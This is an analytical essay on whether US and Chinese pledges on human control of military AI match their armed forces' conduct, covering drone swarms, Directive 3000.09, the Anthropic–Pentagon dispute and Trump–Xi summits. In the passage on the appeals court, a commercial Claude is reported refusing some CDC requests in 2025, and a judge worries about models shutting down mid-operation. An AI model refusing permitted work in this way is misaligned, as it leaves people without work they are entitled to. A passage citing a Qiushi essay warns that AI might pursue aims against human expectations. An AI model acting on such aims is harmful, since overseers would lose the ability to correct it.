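Weapons are better evidence of the PLA's intentions than newspaper articles. In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation publicly demonstrated Atlas, a system in which one operator directs up to 96 fixed-wing drones. According to Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the company claims the drones can identify targets, divide up tasks and strike on their own. If all 96 found a target within the same ten minutes, the operator would have about six seconds to check each one. Atlas still falls outside China's proposed ban because the operator could cancel the attack.

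A public demonstration is partly an advertisement, so the company may have exaggerated. In 2022 Allen wrote that Chinese firms, including some that the military owns, were exporting weapons with advertised "lethal autonomous capabilities". Mako finds that the armed drones China has exported so far are mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to tasks such as navigation and basic targeting. Exaggerated marketing may explain much of the difference.

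As a party to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. It does not publish how it does this, so outsiders cannot see whether anyone tests "appropriate" human involvement before the PLA accepts a weapon. Military exports need approval from both the State Council and the Central Military Commission, so if an exported drone contradicts the diplomats' position, Beijing will find it harder to blame a subsidiary than it did with the ring magnets.

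### How much of this is contradiction

The PLA has not broken a promise by developing autonomous weapons, because China's diplomats never promised to stop developing them. Atlas and similar systems also fall outside the five traits. Anyone who calls these systems proof of bad faith has mistaken a narrow pledge for a broad one, much as the journalists in the Norland example did with the missile turrets. The diplomats deserve some blame, since Zhang's speech to the Security Council made that mistake easy to make.

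China's diplomats and military officers mostly use the same words about human control, but those words cover everything from approving each strike to watching 96 drones, ready to shut them off. An observer can reasonably believe that the PLA will not field a weapon its commanders cannot stop, since neither group seems to want one. It would be a mistake to infer that a person will examine each target, because Chinese officials have not promised that and the PLA's emphasis on speed makes it less likely every year.

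The ministry's language on military advantage is harder to reconcile with the army's. In April 2025 the ministry asked major countries not to pursue an absolute advantage through AI. That August Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote that the PLA should use AI to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Fu is only a professor, and a generational gap may fall short of an absolute advantage. But Xi wants a "world-class" army by the middle of the century, and in March 2025 he told the PLA's delegates to the national legislature to develop new kinds of combat power faster. Xi has also called for human control, so ranking statements by authority cannot show which he would choose if the two conflicted. He probably sees no conflict, since a supervised drone swarm satisfies both.

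The Foreign Ministry's public position did conflict with the PLA's refusal to talk. This may have been a real dispute between the two, or Xi may have been content to let one ask for dialogue while the other declined it. No published evidence shows which explanation is right. Either way, a foreign government that wants to reduce the risk of an accident should press for a meeting with PLA officers, and should not treat a warm statement from the Foreign Ministry as a substitute.

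### A warning from the Party's own journal

In mid-November 2026 a third body, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (some readers translate the Chinese phrase more loosely as "intelligence burst") AI might pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it and put humanity's existence at risk. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks no outlet of such authority has used stronger words on the subject.

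The PLA is the Party's army, so a warning in the Party's journal is closer to its officers than anything the Foreign Ministry publishes. The warning also goes further than Xi's remark in July about preventing loss of control. But the essay may represent only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing AI development. It came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so Beijing may also have had foreign readers in mind.

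The essay also concerned what advanced AI might do by itself. An army could take that danger very seriously and still buy Atlas, because it is different from the danger of a commander trusting a targeting system too much. PLA Daily would be a good place to look for any effect of the essay. Rong and Hu raised similar fears there in January 2025 without visible result. An editorial or a commentator article on the same theme would be the first sign that the army's leadership had adopted them.

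## The State Department, the Pentagon and the White House on military AI, 2023 to 2026

US promises about military AI deserve the same close reading as China's. The State Department launched the best known of them, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his commanders that moving too slowly on AI was more dangerous than fielding AI that did not quite do what they intended.

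### A promise the Pentagon could already keep

Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which prints the text with a commentary. By March 2024, when the State Department gathered the endorsers to plan three working groups, 54 states had endorsed it, not including China (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

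The declaration lists ten measures for governments, including reviewing military AI for legality, having senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, testing it throughout its life, training its users, and being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Any use of AI in war should also be "within a responsible human chain of command and control". None of the measures requires a person to approve individual strikes.

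The text creates no legal duty, and nobody checks whether endorsers follow it. It also called for little change by the American armed forces. The Department of Defense had revised its own rules on autonomous weapons in January 2023, about three weeks before the State Department published its first draft, and the two documents overlap considerably. Keeping such a pledge is therefore weak evidence of good faith. The February draft also included a call for states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the diplomats removed it from the November text.

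It is unclear whether Washington still promotes the declaration. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but neither Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 nor President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security mentions it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

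The department does not read that phrase as requiring a human to approve every strike, though people often do. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American legislators, explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the circumstances. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a stretch of road for an hour and destroy any tank it finds. She has judged that only enemy tanks use the road and that the drone can tell a tank from a tractor. The department may consider that enough, even though nobody looks at the particular tank before the drone fires.

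When the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons came out, a Pentagon official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in an emergency, and the directive does not cover cyber weapons. China would ban a kind of weapon that hardly any commander would want. The US directive names the officials who have to sign, which gives Congress and the courts someone to question.

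Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version, though it may have issued one privately, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read.

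### Speed as policy

Hegseth's strategy is blunter than the directive. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough" were greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Under the memorandum, new commercial models should reach troops within 30 days of public release, and exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

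Two of the strategy's provisions bear on the State Department's promise. One lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", whereas the declaration calls for rigorous testing. The other creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. The strategy does not mention the directive, and nothing public suggests that the board has tried to waive any of it.

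The White House's memorandum is more cautious than the Pentagon's. It requires "rigorous" testing, calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and makes commanders accountable for using AI lawfully. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what Chinese diplomats mean by human control. Its only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

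The memorandum also rescinded a Biden-era predecessor and its attached guidance, which had barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as taking people out of the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Trump told officials to write a replacement policy within 90 days. The memorandum included a classified annex.

The administration says that its predecessors tied up AI adoption in bureaucracy and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers while rivals fielded autonomous weapons. EPIC, a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that he worried a hurried rewrite of the directive might shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise human judgment,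 and asked what the department would do about those risks (Gallego, 2026).

"Removing guardrails" overstates the memorandum's text, which keeps some guardrails and orders new ones. Gallego's worry is harder to dismiss, because the department that must write them had already called such safeguards blockers.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

The January strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already resisting. It had supplied American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024 and won an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

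The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) bases its account largely on undisputed facts. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop all but two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

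On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use a law on wartime production to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

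The department also said in February, through its spokesman Sean Parnell, that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department could easily have said this even if it were false. Its refusal to commit to this in a contract is better evidence of its intentions, because the refusal lost it a supplier whose product Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". But the refusal has two possible explanations. The department may want to keep the option of using Claude in such weapons, or it may object to a company setting any limit on what soldiers do. Hegseth's remark about a veto fits the second explanation, and the court's account of the negotiations contains no evidence of a plan to use Claude in an autonomous weapon.

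### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery, but later dropped most of that argument because Anthropic has no access to the model once the government installs it. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage when they had just threatened to declare the company essential to national security and kept negotiating with it after the designation.

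On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. This worry is different from sabotage, and Lin's finding about access does not fully answer it, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone interfering. Something similar happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was not using the version built for government, and Anthropic largely resolved the problem.

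Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from purchases that the second law covers. Lin's ruling blocked the wider ban on contractors and Trump's order to all agencies.

The administration's supporters treat the issue as a question of who commands the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026) wrote for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's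 Ruling*).

They have a fair point, since few people would want a company's terms of service to decide how a war is fought. But if companies may not set limits, the limits have to come from law or the department's own rules. "Any lawful use" does not by itself hold the department to Directive 3000.09, which it may rewrite or waive, whereas Anthropic's restrictions had been outside the department's control.

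Congress has begun to respond. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes one attempt to put limits into law. By late July, the next defence spending bill contained language that would bar the government from declaring a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the San Francisco hearing.

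### A Coruña and the Treasury

In February 2026, while Hegseth's officials were still negotiating with Anthropic, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on military AI. Only 35 of the 85 governments attending signed its declaration, a non-binding set of 20 principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States declined to sign, though it had endorsed the documents from the earlier summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. China, which had endorsed only the first of those documents, also declined.

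The US refusal was a change of position, and it matched the strategy that Hegseth had issued a month before. China's refusal is more awkward for its diplomats, who had told the UN only months earlier that weapons must be under human control. Signing would have had few drawbacks for them. Beijing may prefer to negotiate at the UN, where it has more influence over the wording, but the refusal suggests that its support for human control does not extend to texts that others drafted.

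The Treasury, rather than the State Department or the Department of War, leads Washington's AI diplomacy with China, which is why Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the November understanding on keeping humans involved. The president's June memorandum gives the Treasury no part in rewriting the rules on autonomous weapons. It assigns the State Department to work out how to share intelligence on foreign AI with allies, but it assigns nobody to discuss military AI with rivals.

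The Commerce Department, not the Treasury, administers the export controls on advanced AI chips, and the two departments have reportedly differed over them. If so, a Chinese negotiator who wins a concession on chips from the Treasury can't be sure that Commerce will grant the licences. Bessent is even further from the people who would have to act on weapons. His account of the November understanding is good evidence of what the president wanted the public to hear, but weak evidence of what the Department of War has been told to do.

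### The view from Beijing

A Chinese analyst could easily collect alarming American quotations, with Hegseth's line about imperfect alignment near the top. That line counts for more than a retired general's remarks on Chinese television because Hegseth runs the department and the line appears in an order. The analyst could add the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring American drone operations together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, ten days after Bessent's interview, Pentagon officials issued an internal memo setting near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

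None of this breaks an American promise. The Political Declaration and the directive both allow autonomous weapons, and a command for drones can keep humans involved in the way Bessent described. But if Allison was right that organisations go on doing what they are set up to do, the new command is a bad sign for any later pledge that would restrict it, because it will have a commander, a budget and a reason to object.

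In 2023 the State Department and the Pentagon largely agreed. In 2026 the White House, the Department of War and the delegation at A Coruña mostly agreed on a different policy. The larger divergence is therefore between two administrations, rather than between honest diplomats and a defiant army, as in the conflict that the CIA's storeroom brought to light in 1975. Beijing has less reason to suspect that American agencies are deceiving one another than to doubt that any American pledge will outlast the president who makes it. A pledge that Congress wrote into law would be harder to drop.

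Beijing can also check much of this itself. The directive is public, and American law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress within 30 days of changing it. Budget requests show planned spending, and the one for fiscal year 2026 included 13.4 billion dollars for autonomous systems. The lawsuit made public a concession that weakened the government's case, as well as emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official that neither side had meant to publish. At Lin's hearing on 30 July, about a dozen members of the public watched her question the government's lawyers, and one of the spectators posted an account online. No Chinese company has sued the PLA over a contract, and outsiders learned of the PLA's refusal to discuss AI risk only because an American official revealed it.

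The American record contains more contradictions partly because more of it is open, so anyone who compared the two countries by counting contradictions would put more trust in the more secretive government. The American record also has gaps. Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum both have classified annexes, and the courts were examining why the department punished a supplier, so they learned little about the weapons it is building.

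The revised Directive 3000.09 would fill part of the gap, if the department publishes it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions in the update, because people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with unsupervised ones. CSIS suggests extending the rules to the software that finds and ranks targets, which the 2023 directive does not treat as a weapon. If the new text kept the senior reviews and adopted either idea, that would be decent evidence that the people who buy the weapons take Bessent's "involved" seriously. Dropping "appropriate levels of human judgment", or making the reviews easier to waive, would be stronger evidence that they don't, because the department would know that Congress, allies and Beijing were going to compare the new text with the old one.

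## The promises Biden, Trump and Xi made about human control, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders had discussed human control of AI several times before Bessent's interview in November 2026. After most of these meetings, each government published its own account. The accounts largely match on procedure, such as when to talk next, but no Chinese account appears to contain the promise about military operations that Bessent described.

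### The decision to use nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's account, the two countries agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

The promise on nuclear weapons is the most precise of the leaders' promises, because it covers a specific weapon and a specific decision. It was also easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Biden's guidance to American agencies backed the promise, but Trump has since rescinded that guidance. Unless the replacement also backs it, American rules now support the promise less than when Biden made it.

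The promise also covers only the final decision. An early-warning system that uses AI could report forty incoming missiles when there are none, leaving a president ten minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, as promised, but based on false information. This is close to the accident that Allen feared when the PLA refused to discuss AI. Lonergan likewise argues that bringing AI into the decision-making of two nuclear powers creates new and possibly destabilising risks.

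### Two lists from one summit

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares their accounts and concludes that they meant different things by the term.

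Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Hours later the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. The two governments described the results on AI as follows.

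| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | a "communication channel for SI incidents" | a "communication channel for AI incidents" |
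| Human control | not in the passage on the dialogue and channel | "AI must be kept under human control", in the account of the leaders' meeting but not in the list of results |

The two governments clearly agreed to talk and to set up a way of warning each other, but they did not jointly announce anything about human control. Beijing included the sentence about human control in its account of the conversation between Trump and Xi, next to a remark about jointly preventing the misuse of AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) attributes to Xi. When China's Foreign Ministry listed what the two sides had agreed, it put the dialogue and the warning channel seventh and left out human control.

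Trump calls AI "super intelligence," or "SI," because he dislikes the older name, but most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The wording matters because a Chinese official who did not want to report the failure of a fairly simple targeting program could point out that nobody would call it superintelligent. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list, published within a day, does not use it. The discrepancy is minor, but Washington announced an agreement that Beijing's own text does not reflect, which is a reason to treat Bessent's account two months later with care.

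### Trade negotiators and an alert channel

The people who arranged the dialogue and the channel were mostly trade negotiators. Before the September summit, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, and American officials proposed a dialogue through which each side could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the May summit, the trade teams had the steadiest channel available because they already met often. The analysis also said the talks would probably lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models.

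In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no start date for the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that it was not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

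Who staffs the channel matters a great deal for military incidents. Suppose PLA software mistakes an American patrol aircraft for an attacker and an officer cancels the response just in time. The Americans would want to know, but the warning would have to pass from an air base to whichever civilian office runs the channel, and the PLA would have to volunteer an embarrassing secret. The Foreign Ministry's slowness over the 2007 missile test is reason to doubt this would work well. A civilian office would probably do better with an accident at a commercial AI company, because Chinese regulators can order the company to report it.

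### The memorandum between the two militaries

Below its eight numbered results, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that the two countries' armed forces had agreed to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on how to prevent crises and communicate during them. The ministry did not mention AI in that sentence. Its passage on AI did not describe the armed forces as parties to an agreement, and its sentence about the AI dialogue did not mention them.

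Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on contacts between the militaries suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). On 13 November, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, spokesperson for China's Defence Ministry, told reporters that officers from both sides had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention. They discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and avoid misunderstanding and misjudgement (China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026)).

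Chen did not mention a signature, and neither military appears to have announced one by early December. A reporter also asked about rumours that Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit China. Such a visit would be an obvious occasion to sign, but Chen said only that the two defence departments were in touch about exchanges at various levels.

The memorandum is still unsigned after ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of reluctance because armies are slow to agree on this kind of wording. The meeting in Washington is mildly encouraging because the PLA has often cut off contact in the past.

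### What Bessent said and what Xinhua reported

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent made three different statements about the result in one CNBC interview, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried.

He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a single drone choosing a single target. He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which seems to allow it to carry out minor ones autonomously. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read literally, this covers only the start of an operation. A commander could approve a week of air strikes and let software pick every target without breaking that commitment.

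Any government that starts a war already meets the last version of the promise. Under the International Law Commission's principle that doubtful wording takes the narrower reading, other states should also expect Washington and Beijing to follow that version, if either of them does.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), came out on the day of the meeting. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, the alert channel or the dialogue, although Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

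Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it attributed the sentence on AI only to Xi. The remarks it attributed to Trump do not mention AI. Chinese officials choose such wording carefully, so Beijing was probably presenting human control as Xi's own position, which Trump had heard.

Trump's account of the same conversation was vaguer than either. He told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that he opposed strong regulation of AI. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's.

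### Silence in Beijing and at the Pentagon

No Chinese body appears to have confirmed Bessent's statement. The Defence Ministry had an opportunity to do so at Chen's press conference on 26 November, a week after the summit. Xinhua's summary of the conference covers Taiwan, the Indian border, Japan's debate about nuclear weapons and a congress on military medicine, but not AI. Chen opened with three announcements, one of them about a December seminar on managing international crises at the PLA's National Defense University (China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026)). The session lasted 81 minutes, so a reporter may have asked about AI without Xinhua including the answer in its summary.

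The PLA's closest thing to a comment was a reprint of Xinhua's summit report, which its English-language news site ran the day the report came out. The reprint shows that the army's editors did not object to Xi's words, but they could hardly have objected.

The Department of War does not appear to have issued an order, directive or comment about the understanding either. Its public rules on autonomous weapons have not changed since the interview.

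There are three plausible explanations for Beijing's silence. Bessent may have heard Xi's general remark about human control during a conversation that touched on war and reported it as a military promise. Xi may have made the promise privately and chosen not to publish it. Or the leaders may have agreed in outline on something that officials have yet to write down. The first seems most likely, because Xi has used almost the same general sentence in public since July and Bessent wanted to present the trip as a success. Beijing has not contradicted Bessent, but this is only weak support for his account, because the account fits China's declared policy and contradicting it would annoy Trump before their next meeting.

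Even if Treasury Secretary Bessent reported the conversation exactly, the public knows of the promise only from what he said on television. The official Chinese-language account of the summit does not mention it.

### Words that nobody has defined

"Major" is the most convenient of the undefined words because each army can decide which operations the promise covers. A campaign with thousands of troops is obviously major, but size is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Killing a foreign general with a single missile is a small operation that could start a war, and software might be able to carry it out faster than a person could review it.

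Bessent's word "involved" could mean approving each strike, watching a swarm with the ability to stop it, or signing the order that sent it out. An officer who has six seconds to read a plan before accepting it is also involved. The Pentagon's directive and the Chinese diplomats' proposals already rely on the equally vague word "appropriate", so either side could claim that humans are involved without changing anything.

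It is also unclear whether the promises cover intelligence work. An agency that uses AI to track a man's phone and passes his location to the air force plays a large part in deciding who will be killed, but it does not launch the operation. Both countries' intelligence services operate partly outside the ordinary military chain of command, so a promise about military decisions may not apply to them.

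Cyber operations are probably outside the understanding. In the same interview, Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and called America's lead in AI the best defence. He treated these attacks as a reason to stay ahead rather than something the new understanding would restrain. The American directive on autonomous weapons also leaves out cyber weapons, which is a large omission because cyberattacks are where software most often acts faster than people can follow.

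### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan argued on 6 November that the September measures are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no enforcement or verification. She thinks it more useful to treat them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of avoiding an unintended war. She expects the Cold War record of such measures to offer some guidance, though both the politics and the technology have changed.

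This seems right about the dialogue and the channel, and it makes them look better than judging them as failed arms control would. Nobody can cheat on an alert channel in the way the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban. The test is whether somebody uses it when an incident occurs and whether somebody answers. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, signed by the US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy, passed this kind of test for years. Officers from the two fleets met regularly to go through complaints, so the people who could cause a collision were the ones talking. The planned crisis memorandum has this advantage, but as far as outsiders can tell, the AI channel does not.

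Bessent's understanding came two weeks after Lonergan's article and is harder to classify. It resembles arms control because it would limit what armed forces may do, but it has no more verification than the measures she described. A government that relied on it as if it were a treaty would make the mistake that Lonergan's distinction helps to avoid.

Private experts have explored the subject further than the governments have. In *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, an American and a Chinese author each discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Agreeing on particular uses would avoid some of the trouble with "major" and "involved", because officials would have to settle whether, say, software may choose the target of a cyberattack. Neither author can commit an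 army, but officials who want to define the terms could draw on their work.

### What the armed forces could do next

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the Chinese account of that meeting lists human involvement in military operations as agreed by both sides, Xi, who commands the PLA, will have publicly confirmed Bessent's claim. If Bessent repeats the claim there and Beijing again publishes only the general sentence about human control, it will be harder to believe that Xi made a specific military promise.

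A remark from Chen in support of the understanding would be useful, though it would commit the PLA to nothing. PLA officers joining the AI dialogue would mean more, because the PLA has previously refused to discuss the subject. A signed crisis memorandum that required each side to report AI failures, among other things, would be better still. Officers would then have to decide who makes the call and how quickly, and would know that the other side could complain if no call came.

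In Washington, Hegseth could write the promise into an order that his Barrier Removal Board has no power to waive. A comparable order from the Central Military Commission might never be published, but traces of it could appear in PLA journals, training courses or the specifications the army gives its suppliers. A requirement that every drone record who approved its strike, and when, would be a good sign, since an army would not accept the added cost and delay just for appearances. A successor to Atlas that gave each operator far fewer than 96 drones to watch would also be a good sign.

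## What the cases share, and how far a conflicting statement should move a judgement

An observer would learn more about the American and Chinese armed forces from a signed crisis memorandum or a published order than from another speech on human control. How much more depends partly on earlier cases in which one part of a state made a promise and another part acted, or seemed to act, against it.

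| Case | Who promised | Who diverged | What the diplomats knew | What revealed it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–1992 | Soviet government, by treaty | Army and Biopreparat, with the leaders' approval | Most knew nothing; senior ones knew enough by 1990 | A defector | Yeltsin's admission |
| Russian military laboratories, from 1992 | Yeltsin | Defence Ministry | Unclear | Another defector | Talks failed, no visits |
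| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989 | Soviet government, by treaty | Defence Ministry and General Staff | Foreign minister knew by 1987 | American satellites | Admission and demolition |
| CIA shellfish toxin, 1970–1975 | Nixon | One CIA branch | Nothing | An officer inside the CIA | Senate hearings |
| American germ defence projects, 1997–2001 | US government, by treaty | CIA and Pentagon | Some knew of the mock bomb | Officials who talked to reporters | White House defended the work |
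| Ring magnets, 1994–1996 | Chinese government, by treaty | State-owned exporter | Unknown | American intelligence | New pledge, then export licensing |
| Anti-satellite test, 2007 | Foreign Ministry, in its campaign for a treaty | PLA | Probably nothing | American monitoring | Confirmed after twelve days; more tests followed |
| Chinese military AI, 2016–2026 | Foreign Ministry, later Xi | PLA, by refusing talks | Unknown | A former Pentagon official | Unresolved |
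| American military AI, 2023–2026 | State Department under Biden | White House and Department of War under Trump | The change was public | Published orders | Unresolved |

### Patterns and exceptions

No foreign ministry was the first to reveal a divergence. In the Soviet, Russian and Chinese cases, outsiders learned of it from satellites, intelligence agencies or people who had left the system. In the older American cases, insiders told their director or a reporter. Diplomats knew anywhere from nothing to almost everything, but they usually gave foreign governments the same kind of assurance. The main exception was January 2007, when Chinese diplomats had no assurance ready.

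Few of the cases involve an army defying a well-meaning leader. Brezhnev's leadership approved the Soviet biological programme, Hu Jintao had probably approved the anti-satellite weapon, and Hegseth's AI strategy follows the president's policy. The clearest defiance was at the CIA, where a handful of people kept 11 grams of poison in a storeroom. The Russian laboratories may be another example, if Yeltsin meant what he promised. An observer who learns that a country's diplomats did not know about a programme should therefore be slow to conclude that its leader did not know either.

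Exposure alone often changed little. Construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar went on for years after Washington first protested, and Gorbachev gave it up when it was blocking a treaty he wanted. China tightened its nuclear export rules after the quarrel over the magnets had held up American loans. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the older example of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew Germany was violating but lacked the will to enforce. Exposure was enough in the CIA's case because nobody senior wanted the toxin.

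### The cases nobody hears about

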